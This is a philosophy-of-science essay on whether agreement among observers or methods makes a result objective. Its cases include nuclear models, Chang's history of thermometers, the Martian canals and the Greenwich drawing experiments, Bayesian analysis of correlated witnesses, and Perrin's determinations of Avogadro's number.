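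Massimi extended the account to the nucleus in *Perspectival Realism* (2022). Mineralogists, chemists and others had collected data on how common different isotopes are (isotopes are forms of an element that differ in their number of neutrons). To learn about nuclear stability from these data, physicists also needed a model that explained why some nuclei are stable and others are not. Massimi compares such models to an architect's blueprints, which carpenters and masons can all use to draw conclusions about the same house, even though the blueprints are partial and distorted. She counts a phenomenon as real if it is a stable event that people can infer from varied data, by different methods and in different communities. This criterion resembles Douglas's convergent objectivity more than agreement among users of a single model.

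Massimi also wants people to judge each perspective's claims from other perspectives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a scientific community has its own rules for deciding whether a claim is true, but it must also expect later and rival communities to test the claim. These communities share standards such as precision, although what counts as precise changes. A mass formula with an error of a few MeV was a success in 1935 but would be a failure today. The claim that nucleons attract one another at short range has survived this kind of testing, while the claim that the elements end near number 104 has not. Massimi holds that truth depends on nature, so she treats agreement between perspectives only as evidence that a claim is true.

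This fits the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists did not know what structure a nucleus could have, but it fits present practice less well. In 2018 Massimi herself distinguished models that explore possibilities from models that physicists build to fit things they already know to exist, and a mass formula with five fitted coefficients looks like the second kind. Its value of 8.76 MeV per nucleon for iron-56 is about actual iron. Whether nucleons in lead move freely is also a question about actual lead, and it remains even if models need not correspond to things part by part.

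### Criticism of Massimi

The review of *Perspectival Realism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Massimi's view is realist only where it is not perspectival. Massimi says that stable events in nature display lawlike connections, such as the one between the charge of cathode rays and how they bend in a magnetic field, and that these connections would be the same if no scientific perspective had ever existed. Perspectives enter when people infer phenomena from data and sort them into natural kinds, and someone who rejects realism could accept all of that. In the nuclear case, the energy needed to remove a neutron drops sharply once a nucleus has more than 126 neutrons, whoever measures it. Perspectives help explain how people discovered this drop, which does not depend on them.

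Massimi could accept much of this, since she describes her project as a theory of how people come to know the world, not of what exists. The reviewers' objection to her account of natural kinds is harder to answer. She defines a kind partly by how communities have grouped phenomena over time, which blurs the difference between what is in the world and what people think is in it. Lead-208 would have had a full shell even if physicists had never grouped it with other magic nuclei.

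Potochnik, in a critical notice also titled *Perspectival Realism*, doubts that scientists with different perspectives settle their differences as often as Massimi needs them to. For example, geneticists and neuroscientists continue to define human aggression differently because their definitions suit different purposes. Potochnik suggests that science may give knowledge of patterns that cut across one another, with no single set of kinds on which everyone will agree.

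Physicists did combine the liquid-drop and shell models, which seems at first to support Massimi's view. But Potochnik also points out that Massimi defines a perspective broadly, as a community's knowledge, instruments and methods, and asks whether her examples of negotiation happen within perspectives that people partly share. That appears to be true of the nucleus, since users of both models accepted quantum mechanics, trusted the same instruments and fitted their models to the same measured masses. Their agreement is therefore less independent than agreement between two separate traditions. A better test is to predict the mass of a nucleus before anyone has measured it.

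### Calculating nuclei from the forces between nucleons

The conflict might disappear if physicists could derive the properties of nuclei without assuming either a drop or shells. In *Challenges in Nuclear Structure Theory*, Nazarewicz (2016) describes the goal as a single framework for nuclei, their reactions and their decays, and says theorists had solved "various bits and pieces" of the problem. In one approach, physicists first work out the forces among two or three nucleons, mainly from experiments in which nucleons scatter off one another and from the lightest nuclei. They then solve the equations of quantum mechanics for all the nucleons in a larger nucleus. Such calculations began with very light nuclei and now reach lead-208.

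In these calculations, the near-constant binding energy per nucleon and the extra stability at magic numbers both follow from the same forces. This is strong evidence that the nucleus does not have contradictory properties, and it counts against Morrison's claim that the models leave realists with nothing to believe. A realist can believe in the nucleons and the forces, and treat the liquid-drop and shell models as approximations that work for different purposes.

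The calculations have not replaced the older models. Several versions of the forces fit the scattering data about equally well but give somewhat different results for heavy nuclei. Many of the methods also begin with nucleons in filled shells and then correct for how they disturb one another, so the shell model is part of the calculation. Fission is still too complicated to calculate in this way from start to finish. This answers one side of Massimi's dilemma. Physicists may need several models even if one is more accurate, because the accurate one is too slow or difficult to use. Massimi similarly argues that a model built from quarks, the particles inside nucleons, may be more fundamental but does not help someone who wants to know how stars make elements.

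In these calculations, how freely nucleons move also depends on how physicists write the forces. They can rewrite the forces mathematically so that the nucleons' motion looks different but every energy stays the same. In one version, a sizeable share of the nucleons are in close, fast-moving pairs at any moment. In another, such pairs are rare and the nucleons move almost independently, as in the shell model. The nucleons' independence is therefore defined only relative to a version, just as the time between two events is defined only relative to an observer. If the rewriting is complete, removing a neutron from lead-209 takes the same energy in every version.

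## Thermometers: agreement when there is nothing to check against

Nuclear physicists could check the liquid-drop and shell models against measured masses. The people who built the first thermometers had no measured temperatures to check them against, because it takes a thermometer to measure one. The philosopher Hasok Chang studied how they managed in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, breaks the difficulty into four steps:

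1. Scientists want to measure a quantity, here temperature, that they cannot observe directly.
2. They infer it from something they can observe, such as the length of a column of mercury.
3. The inference requires a law that gives the temperature for each length.
4. To discover or test this law, they would have to know the temperatures already.

Early instrument makers marked 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, and divided the space between into equal degrees. This assumes that the fluid expands by the same amount for every degree. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 25, 50 and 75, an alcohol thermometer reads 22, 44 and 70, and a water thermometer reads 5, 26 and 57. At most one of these fluids can expand evenly, but people who owned only alcohol thermometers would all have agreed on 44 at the temperature where mercury reads 50.

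Even the boiling point took work to establish. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the best thermometers of the 1770s differed on it by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters found that the steam above boiling water at a fixed pressure was a steadier standard.

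De Luc also tested the fluids by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water. He reasoned that the mixture must be exactly halfway between them, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But the mixture is halfway only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton argued that such mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy that they were cooler. To settle this, they would have needed a thermometer they all trusted.

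### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault asked an easier question. He set aside which type of thermometer was right and tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another:

1. Build several thermometers of one type that differ in a way that should not matter, such as the kind of glass.
2. Mark 0 and 100 on each of them at the same two fixed points.
3. Expose them to the same temperatures elsewhere on the scale and compare the readings.
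4. Reject the type if the readings differ by more than experimental error.

Mercury thermometers failed. These are some of his readings in degrees Celsius, with those of an air thermometer for comparison:

| Air | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 |
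| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

At the highest temperature, the crystal and ordinary-glass thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Glass expands about a seventh as much as mercury, so the kind of glass affects the reading. The glass matters much less in an air thermometer, because air expands about twenty times as much as mercury.

Regnault compared thermometers filled with air of different densities. At 0°C, the air in one was at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury and the air in the other was at 583. He calculated the temperature from the rise in pressure. At the hottest point, both pressures had risen to 2.22 times their starting values, and the thermometers read 339.68 and 339.39 degrees. The difference of 0.29 degrees was the largest in the series. But at about 320°C, a thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide read almost 3 degrees lower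 than one filled with air.

Regnault's method was still partly circular, because he used mercury thermometers, the type he had rejected, to correct for the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus. Chang thinks this was legitimate because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers agree well at low temperatures. If the tubes held 1% of the air and the mercury thermometer was off by one degree, the final reading would be wrong by only about 0.02 degrees, even at 330°C.

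The test assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If a bath of oil could have two temperatures at once, the readings of 360.5 and 354 might both be correct. Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can prove this principle, and he allows that it may be false. It can also mislead people who describe the situation incompletely. In the relativity example, someone who applied it to the flashes of light without counting the observer's motion as part of the situation would conclude that the passenger's watch or Earth's clocks must be faulty.

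### What the agreement left open

If two thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when their readings match. Regnault tested reliability, which means getting the same result again or from another instrument. A reliable thermometer may still lack validity, which means measuring what one intends to measure.

Suppose someone replaced every reading t on every air thermometer with t²/100. The thermometers would still read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, but 50 would become 25. Any two thermometers that agreed before would still agree. So comparing air thermometers with one another cannot show whether a bath is at 50 degrees or 25. It can show that two baths are equally hot, or that one is hotter than the other.

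Different kinds of thermometer can also agree on a wrong value. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which converts temperature into an electric current. He got −40.5°C, and NYU's notes report that six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of this. Mercury actually freezes at −38.8°C, so all seven readings were more than a degree too low.

Regnault was also fortunate to get a clear result. Chang points out that several types of thermometer might have passed the test and still disagreed with one another, or that every type might have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the procedure yielded at best a reliable instrument, not necessarily the one that best tracked a real temperature. Giere would treat the air thermometer as a perspective, like the gamma-ray telescope in his example, and comparing two air thermometers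 does not take anyone outside that perspective.

### Thomson's two scales

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised the agreement among Regnault's air thermometers but called their scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a scale that did not depend on air or any other substance, so he based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which do work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson therefore defined the degree so that a unit of heat passing from one body to another one degree colder could do the same amount of work anywhere on the scale.

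At the time he believed, like Carnot, that an engine passes on all the heat it receives, much as a waterwheel passes on all its water. James Joule's experiments later convinced him that an engine converts some of the heat into work. In 1854 Thomson gave a new definition, in which the temperatures of two bodies are in the same ratio as the heat an ideal engine takes from one and gives to the other:

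> T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

For example, an ideal engine that takes 373 joules from boiling water gives 273 joules to melting ice and does 100 joules of work. If the two bodies are 100 degrees apart, their temperatures must be 373 and 273 degrees above absolute zero.

Neither definition refers to a particular substance, but the two scales differ. A body at 50 on the air thermometer is at 53.3 on Thomson's first scale and within a tenth of a degree of 50 on his second. A body at 200 on the air thermometer is at 180.4 on the first scale. Absolute zero, about −273 on the air thermometer, is infinitely far down on the first scale. According to NYU's notes, Thomson adopted the second definition after Joule suggested a convenient link with the air thermometer. So the theory established a ratio of heats that is the same for every substance, but Thomson chose how to turn that ratio into degrees, guided by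 the instruments people already used.

### Correcting the gas thermometer

Nobody can build Thomson's ideal engine, which must have no friction and never let heat flow between bodies at different temperatures. But the theory also implies that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room and do not attract one another, would give the second scale exactly. Joule and Thomson measured how far real gases depart from this ideal by forcing them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature, whereas air comes out slightly cooler. They calculated that an air thermometer reads about 299.6 when the absolute scale gives 300°C. Regnault's two air thermometers never differed by as much as this 0.4 degree error, so they agreed with each other better than with the absolute scale.

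Joule and Thomson had to measure the cooling with thermometers that nobody had yet corrected. A formula that Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier used in 1887 shows why this does little harm. They wrote the gas law as

> pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, T the absolute temperature and φ the gas's small departure from ideal behaviour. To calculate φ one needs T, the quantity one is trying to find. The solution is to start with the uncorrected reading, calculate φ, use it to get a better value of T, and repeat. At the boiling point of water and normal pressure, φ is 0.001173 × (273/373)³, or about 0.00046. A starting temperature that is one degree wrong therefore changes the result by only 0.0014 degrees, and after a second round the error is about two millionths of a degree.

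This shows that the calculation settles on a value, but the formula for φ could still be wrong. Chang says physicists must also check that thermometers with different gases approach the same temperature once their readings are corrected using theory. This check repeats Regnault's test with the corrected readings.

Physicists later defined the kelvin as 1/273.16 of the temperature at which ice, water and water vapour can exist together. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019) explains the current definition, which fixes the Boltzmann constant k at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This constant relates temperature to the energy of molecular motion, so physicists can now find a temperature from measurements of other quantities. In a thin gas, for instance, the speed of sound u is given by

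> u² = γkT/m,

where m is the mass of a molecule and γ is 5/3 for a gas of single atoms such as argon. If sound travels through argon at 307.8 metres a second, the temperature is about 273.16 kelvins.

An international committee required precise measurements of the Boltzmann constant by at least two fundamentally different methods before its value could be fixed. *The Boltzmann Project* (Fischer, Fellmuth and colleagues, 2018) explains that one method alone could contain a hidden error. Physicists met the requirement by measuring the speed of sound in gases, the electrical properties of helium and the electrical noise in a resistor.

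### Improvement without a foundation

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists use a system they suspect is imperfect to learn something, then use what they learn to correct the system. People first judged heat by touch, and trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Later they trusted thermometers more than touch, for example when a cave felt warmer in winter but a thermometer showed it was warmer in summer. Chang compares this to using his scratched glasses to examine the scratches on them. Physicists eventually corrected even the original fixed points. The international scale of 1968 put the boiling point of water at exactly 100°C, but on the 1990 scale it is about 99.97°C.

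On this view, no measurement needs a foundation beyond doubt. NYU's notes quote Chang's argument that scientists can judge progress only by qualities they can assess, such as precision, consistency and scope. Nobody can compare a reading directly with the truth, so progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth". Chang also says the real values of an abstract quantity like absolute temperature "only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization", meaning once people have matched its definition to a workable procedure.

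The argument about judging progress is persuasive, but the claim about real values is harder to accept. Whether a furnace in 1700 was hot enough to melt copper did not depend on whether anyone could measure its temperature. Chang could reply that a number exists only within a system of measurement, and Thomson's two scales support him. But if an ideal engine had run between that furnace and a block of ice, the ratio of the heat it took in to the heat it gave off would have been the same on either scale.

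Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but argues that measurement still reveals facts that do not depend on human interests. People can redraw a category to fit an awkward case, but once they have decided to use numbers, they cannot decide that 112.2 and 100 are the same. Experimenters preferred certain vessels for boiling water because they gave repeatable readings, and no convention could have made the readings repeat. Isaac concludes that successful measurement finds stable points in the world, and that the pattern of distances between these points will survive changes of theory.

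Isaac is right that precise, repeated agreement depends on what the world is like, but the claim about distances goes too far. On Thomson's second scale, a bath at 50 is almost exactly halfway between melting ice and boiling water. On the first scale, the gaps between the bath and those two points are 53.3 and 46.7 degrees. Both scales have the same stable points in the same order, so Isaac would have to appeal to a theory of heat or to convenience to prefer one pattern of distances.

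### Did agreement or theory make temperature objective?

On the constitutive reading, Regnault's comparisons made air-thermometer temperature objective up to about 340°C, within a margin of 0.3 degrees. Joule and Thomson then corrected the air thermometer because theory implied that air was not quite ideal and their experiment showed by how much, not because Regnault's instruments had begun to disagree. A defender of the constitutive reading could say that they replaced one agreed scale with a better one. But their reason for the correction fits the evidential reading better, since they treated the agreement as a good sign that could still mislead.

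Theory also explains the agreement. In a thin gas the molecules are far apart, so its pressure depends almost entirely on how many there are and how fast they move. Air at different densities therefore gives nearly the same scale. Sulphur dioxide does not, because its molecules attract one another more strongly. Agreement alone would give no reason to expect one gas to give a consistent scale and another not to.

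Still, Regnault didn't need this theory, and Thomson used Regnault's data to calculate his first scale. An explanation of agreement can also be false. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the same simple gas law from the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Physicists later gave up caloric but kept the air thermometer. The agreement was more secure than Laplace's explanation, but it established less because it could not show that equal steps on the thermometer were equal steps in temperature.

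Modern laboratories deliberately treat agreement and correctness as separate questions. They usually calibrate thermometers to the International Temperature Scale of 1990, which assigns exact values to repeatable events such as the freezing of pure metals. BIPM states that these values remain in force even if later research shows that they are biased. Physicists separately estimate how far the scale departs from thermodynamic temperature, and Gaiser (2022) updates those estimates for temperatures below 335 kelvins. Near room temperature the difference is a few thousandths of a degree, so two laboratories can agree to within a ten-thousandth of a degree while both differ from the thermodynamic temperature by more than that.

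## Canals on Mars and the counting of molecules: shared error and independent methods

Physicists know the approximate size of the error that laboratories share when they use the same temperature scale. In the late nineteenth century, many astronomers shared an error without knowing it. They agreed that long, straight lines crossed the surface of Mars, but Mars has no such lines.

The Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli mapped the lines from Milan in 1877, when Mars was unusually close to Earth, using a 22-centimetre telescope. He called them *canali*, which means channels or grooves but came into English as "canals". Other astronomers soon reported them too, including Henri Perrotin and Louis Thollon in Nice, who had one of the largest telescopes of the time. In 1892 William Pickering, observing from the mountains of Peru, saw small round spots where the lines met, and others soon saw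 the spots too. The American Percival Lowell founded an observatory to study Mars and argued that intelligent beings had dug the canals to carry water from the melting polar ice. Some maps showed hundreds of canals, each with its own name.

These skilled observers stared through their telescopes for hours, waiting for moments when the air was still. But they all used human eyes to look at a small, blurred disc through the Earth's atmosphere. After 1877 they could also consult Schiaparelli's map to see where the lines were supposed to be. Even so, they never agreed completely. Schiaparelli himself thought Lowell had imagined much of the detail in his drawings, and some observers saw no lines at all.

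### The Greenwich schoolboys

The British astronomer E. Walter Maunder suggested in 1894 that the eye was joining up details too small to see separately. To test this, he and J. E. Evans showed drawings of Mars to boys at the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, most aged twelve to fourteen. *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars* (1903) describes thirteen experiments, usually with about twenty boys.

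The boys knew nothing about the canals or how Mars looks through a telescope. They sat 15 to 62 feet from a disc three to six inches across, and each had a sheet of paper with a circle on it. Evans and Maunder told them to draw everything they could see and be sure of, gave no hint about lines, and watched to make sure nobody copied.

For the most informative experiments, they took one of Schiaparelli's drawings, left out the canals, and scattered small irregular marks over the disc, some of them winding like rivers. The boys made 55 drawings of it, not counting those by seven boys who had moved further back for a second attempt. The drawings contained 147 canals:

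| Distance (feet) | Drawings | Canals per drawing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 23 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 25 to 26 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 28 to 29 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 33 to 34 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 37 to 38 | 11 | 1.3 |

The boys nearest the disc could often see the marks as they were, and most of those at the back saw no marks. For boys in between, the marks were large enough to notice but too small to make out, and they ran together into lines. The boys needed a visual angle about three times as large to separate two neighbouring marks as to see a single dot. The range of distances at which lines appeared could be quite narrow. In the first experiment, the disc had six black dots and no lines. Fourteen boys at about 25, 29 and 41 feet drew no canals, but five of the six boys at about 35 feet joined dots with fine, straight lines.

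The boys often made the same mistake, contrary to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's argument for trusting agreement. Three boys in different seats drew the same short canal, which was neither on the disc nor on Schiaparelli's maps, and the experimenters named it "Allen's Canal" after one of them. Eleven boys drew a line where the disc had a grey patch, and only three drew the patch. Overall, the boys agreed more about the canals than about the broad features actually on the disc. Choosing better observers would not have helped, because the boys who drew most accurately also tended to draw the most canals.

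A defender of the canals could reply that the experiments explain how people might see lines that aren't there, but don't show that Mars has none. Evans and Maunder answer with another experiment, in which they put real lines on the disc. Ten of eleven boys drew them without hesitation, even from the back. People can see a long line that is much narrower than the smallest dot they can see. Evans and Maunder therefore argue that if Mars had lines like those on the maps, every astronomer would see them and there would be no controversy. This argument is persuasive for lines as dark as the ones on the disc, but less so for very faint ones. They conclude that astronomers honestly drew what they saw, but that the canals had "no more objective existence" than the lines the boys had imagined in the earlier experiments.

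Lowell's observatory tried to settle the question with photographs. *First photographs of the canals of Mars* (1906) presents them as "objective proof" that the canals were real. A camera is free of an observer's expectations, but somebody still has to look at the photograph. The air also blurs a photograph as it blurs the view through a telescope, so fine marks can run together on the plate as they can in the eye.

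Better views settled the question. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi observed Mars with a telescope 83 centimetres wide, almost four times the width of Schiaparelli's, and saw no canals. New photographs from an observatory in the Pyrenees did not support them either. Most astronomers lost interest in the canals, although a 1965 reference book still said that most would probably accept that some roughly linear markings existed. Later that year the spacecraft Mariner 4 flew past Mars and photographed craters. Spacecraft have since mapped the planet in detail and found none of the lines, although one of the canals may correspond to a great canyon.

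The canal maps did predict observations within narrow limits, though. An astronomer with a similar telescope who knew the maps had a fair chance of drawing lines in the same places. As with the dress, the constitutive reading would make this shared mistake nearly objective if its defenders limited the range to small telescopes on Earth. But believers in the canals also predicted that a better view would show the lines more clearly, and that was wrong.

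### What agreement is worth

The boys worked separately, but that is not enough to make their drawings independent evidence of whether a disc has lines on it. If one boy draws a line where there is none, this suggests that the marks are the right size to run together, so the next boy is more likely to draw one too.

Suppose an observer reports a line with probability 0.8 if it is there and 0.2 if it is not. A report is then four times as likely if the line is real, so it multiplies the odds that the line is real by 4. Five independent reports multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. Someone who started with even odds would end up 99.9% sure that the line is real.

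Now add a 10% chance of a common cause that makes all five report a line whether or not there is one. If the line is real, they all report it with probability 0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1, which is 0.395. If it is not, they still do so with probability 0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1, or 0.1003. The five reports together now multiply the odds by only 3.9, slightly less than one observer who is certainly independent, and the person who began with even odds ends up 80% sure. For n observers and a common cause of probability c, the factor is

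> [(1 − c) × 0.8ⁿ + c] / [(1 − c) × 0.2ⁿ + c].

| Unanimous reports | No common cause | 1% chance of one | 10% chance of one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 29 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 12 | 2.0 |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Even when a line is real, twenty fallible observers working independently would all report it only about once in 87 times. If all twenty do report a line, a common cause is therefore the more likely explanation, and their reports are almost no evidence that the line is real. The factor by which agreement raises the odds of a real line can never exceed 1/c, where c is the probability of a common cause, however many observers there are. If c is 10%, the factor must stay below 10, so finding out whether there is a common cause is more useful than recruiting more observers.

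One dissenter can make the evidence stronger. If four observers report the line and the fifth does not, the common cause cannot have been present, because it would have led all five to report the line. The four reports multiply the odds by 256 and the dissent divides them by 4, for a net factor of 64, compared with 3.9 when all five agree.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, find the same pattern in police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt rises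 to about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls, reaching 52% with thirteen. Even if one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. A court of 23 judges tried ordinary capital cases, and if all 23 found the defendant guilty, he went free. The Talmud's stated reason is that judges must put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues think the rule is also sound for a different reason, which is that so many people would rarely agree unless something had gone wrong with the trial.

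This result holds only if witnesses in a biased line-up are no more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. If they were even slightly more likely to pick the guilty one, confidence would fall at first and then rise again as more witnesses agreed, though the recovery might take hundreds of witnesses.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. If each juror is right 80% of the time, a majority of five jurors is right 94% of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 99% of the time. The theorem is a good argument for asking many people. But if there is a 10% chance that something misleads all the jurors at once, even an enormous jury will be wrong at least 10% of the time.

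In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat a witness's reliability as another thing to learn from the evidence. Suppose each of two witnesses has an even chance of knowing who committed a crime, and otherwise picks a suspect at random. If there are two suspects and both witnesses name the same one, that suspect is guilty with probability 90%. With a hundred suspects, the probability is 99%, even though each suspect was much less likely to be guilty at the start. Two people who are guessing will hardly ever pick the same name out of a hundred, so their agreement is good evidence that they are not guessing.

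Erik Olsson adds in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement counts only if the witnesses are independent and each report has some value by itself. The Greenwich experiments give a rough idea of the value of one boy's report. At the distance where small marks run together, five of six boys drew lines when the disc had only dots, and ten of eleven drew lines when it had lines. A boy's drawing of lines therefore favours lines over dots by a factor of only about 1.1, and five such drawings together by about 1.5. But when nineteen boys drew a disc with only the large dark regions of Mars and no small marks, none drew canals. The drawings of lines are thus strong evidence that the disc has some fine detail, but almost no evidence that the detail consists of lines. Astronomers could reasonably have concluded the same about Mars.

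### A light that stood still

Observers can also lose their independence by listening to one another. In 1935 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published experiments in which people sat in a completely dark room and watched a tiny point of light. The light stood still, but a light appears to move when nothing near it is visible for comparison. In each session, Sherif asked people a hundred times how far it had moved.

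People tested alone gradually settled on a typical distance, which varied greatly from person to person. When two or three people sat together and called out their estimates, the estimates converged over several sessions. Those who began in a group stayed close to the group's figure when Sherif later tested them alone. Most of them said the others had not influenced them, so asking observers whether they are independent is a poor way to find out.

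The correct distance was zero, so the group's figure was reliable but not valid. Someone who saw only the final estimates might mistake their agreement for precision. The estimates people made alone would be more informative, because their large differences suggest that something is wrong with the measurement.

Evans and Maunder prevented this problem by keeping the boys from copying each other, but the boys' eyes could still all make the same error. Keeping people apart also doesn't help if they all start with the same assumption, as members of a profession sometimes do. Using methods that would go wrong for different reasons gives better protection.

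### Counting molecules

The French physicist Jean Perrin used such methods to count molecules. Many scientists around 1900 still doubted that molecules existed or that physics needed them. Chemists could compare the weights of atoms but could not say what any single atom weighed. Perrin (1926) explains in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* that if all atoms became a thousand times smaller, the laws and formulas of chemistry would stay the same. The missing figure was Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen or the equivalent amount of any other substance. Physicists had estimated it from the viscosity of gases (their resistance to flow), but the results ranged from 40 to 120 × 10²².

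Perrin's own method used Brownian motion, the constant, irregular jiggling of tiny grains in water. He supposed that the grains behave like giant molecules and so thin out with height, as air does in the atmosphere. In one of his emulsions, the number of grains roughly halved with every 30 micrometres of height. Oxygen at the same temperature would thin by half every 5.4 kilometres, which is 180 million times as far, so a grain must weigh 180 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. The grains were 0.42 micrometres across and weighed about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ grams after subtracting the buoyancy of the water. An oxygen molecule therefore weighs about 4.6 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 70 × 10²² molecules.

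According to Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Perrin had taken 16,000 readings by October 1908, with grains of different sizes, and got 70.5 × 10²² each time. In a book of 1913 he listed thirteen ways to find N. Here are some of them, in units of 10²²:

| What physicists measured | Values up to 1909 | Perrin's list of 1913 |
| --- | --- | --- |
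| The viscosity of gases | 40 to 120 | 62 |
| How grains in water thin out with height | 70.5 | 68.3 |
| How far the grains wander in a given time | 70.5 | 68.8 |
| The light and heat given off by a hot body | 61 and 77 | 64 |
| The electric charge on an ion or a small sphere | 43 to 96 | 68 |
| The particles given off by radium | 62 to 77 | 60 to 71 |

The methods have little in common. In one radium method, physicists count the alpha particles that radium gives off, for example by the flashes they make on a screen. Each alpha particle becomes a helium atom. A gram of radium, together with its decay products, gives off roughly 136 billion alpha particles a second and produces roughly 0.16 cubic centimetres of helium a year. That volume therefore contains about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ atoms, which works out to about 60 × 10²² in the 22,400 cubic centimetres that a standard amount of gas fills. An error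 in Perrin's weighing of his grains would have changed his own result without affecting the count of flashes.

The answers could also have been very different. Coko notes that Perrin considered any value from zero to infinity possible beforehand. Suppose a method that had nothing to do with molecules could give any value from 10²¹ to 10²⁷, with every factor of ten equally likely. About once in 62 tries, it would give a value between 60 and 75 × 10²², where all thirteen of Perrin's values fell. Three independent methods of this kind would all do so about once in 240,000 tries. Bovens and Hartmann's point about the hundred suspects applies here, with many more possible answers. The boys had far fewer, since they could mostly either join up the dots in front of them or leave them alone.

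Nor did physicists simply adjust their results to match. Perrin said he was lucky that most of the early measurements took place at about the same time as his, before the researchers knew one another's results. Some experiments disagreed at first. In 1905 Albert Einstein had worked out how far a grain should wander in a time t:

> average of x² = RTt / (3πηrN),

where x is the distance along one direction, R the gas constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity of the liquid and r the radius of the grain. Three experimenters failed to confirm the formula, and one of them, Victor Henri, concluded that it did not apply to his grains. Perrin trusted his height measurements and suspected that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. But when he and his students tried the formula on grains of accurately known size, they got 70.5 × 10²² again.

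These two methods are less independent than they look, because both use the radius of the grains. If Perrin measured the radius 4% too small, his value of N would be 4% too high from the wandering and 13% too high from the heights, because a grain's weight depends on the cube of its radius. The accepted value of N today is 60.2 × 10²². Eleven of the thirteen values in the 1913 list are higher than that, and the list's average is about 10% too high. So the agreement was much better evidence that N was near 60 × 10²² than that it was 68 × 10²².

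Some philosophers doubt that agreement was decisive. Coko reports Robert Hudson's view that Perrin had one very reliable method, based on the distribution of grains by height, and used it to check the others. Coko replies that this method depended on many uncertain assumptions, such as that the gas laws apply to visible grains. No single experiment could have tested both the value of N and these assumptions, but it would have been a remarkable coincidence for very different methods to agree if their assumptions were badly wrong. Regnault had much less evidence of this kind because he mainly compared thermometers of one type.

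### Did Perrin show that molecules exist?

In 1984, Wesley Salmon took Perrin's results as evidence for a common cause. The common cause in the arithmetic above made agreement worthless because it misled the observers. On Salmon's account, the common cause of Perrin's results is the molecules themselves. The thinning of the grains and the helium from radium both depend on how many molecules there are, so the two calculations give similar answers. If there were no molecules, the agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence.

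van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, thinks that realists have misread the history. On his account, Perrin was not trying to prove that molecules exist, and took it for granted that gases and liquids consist of particles. The trouble with the theory was that it contained quantities, such as the mass and number of molecules, that nobody could determine. A good physical theory must allow people to find the value of each of its quantities by measurement, and different measurements must give the same value. Perrin completed this work for the molecular theory, which van Fraassen calls giving it an empirical grounding.

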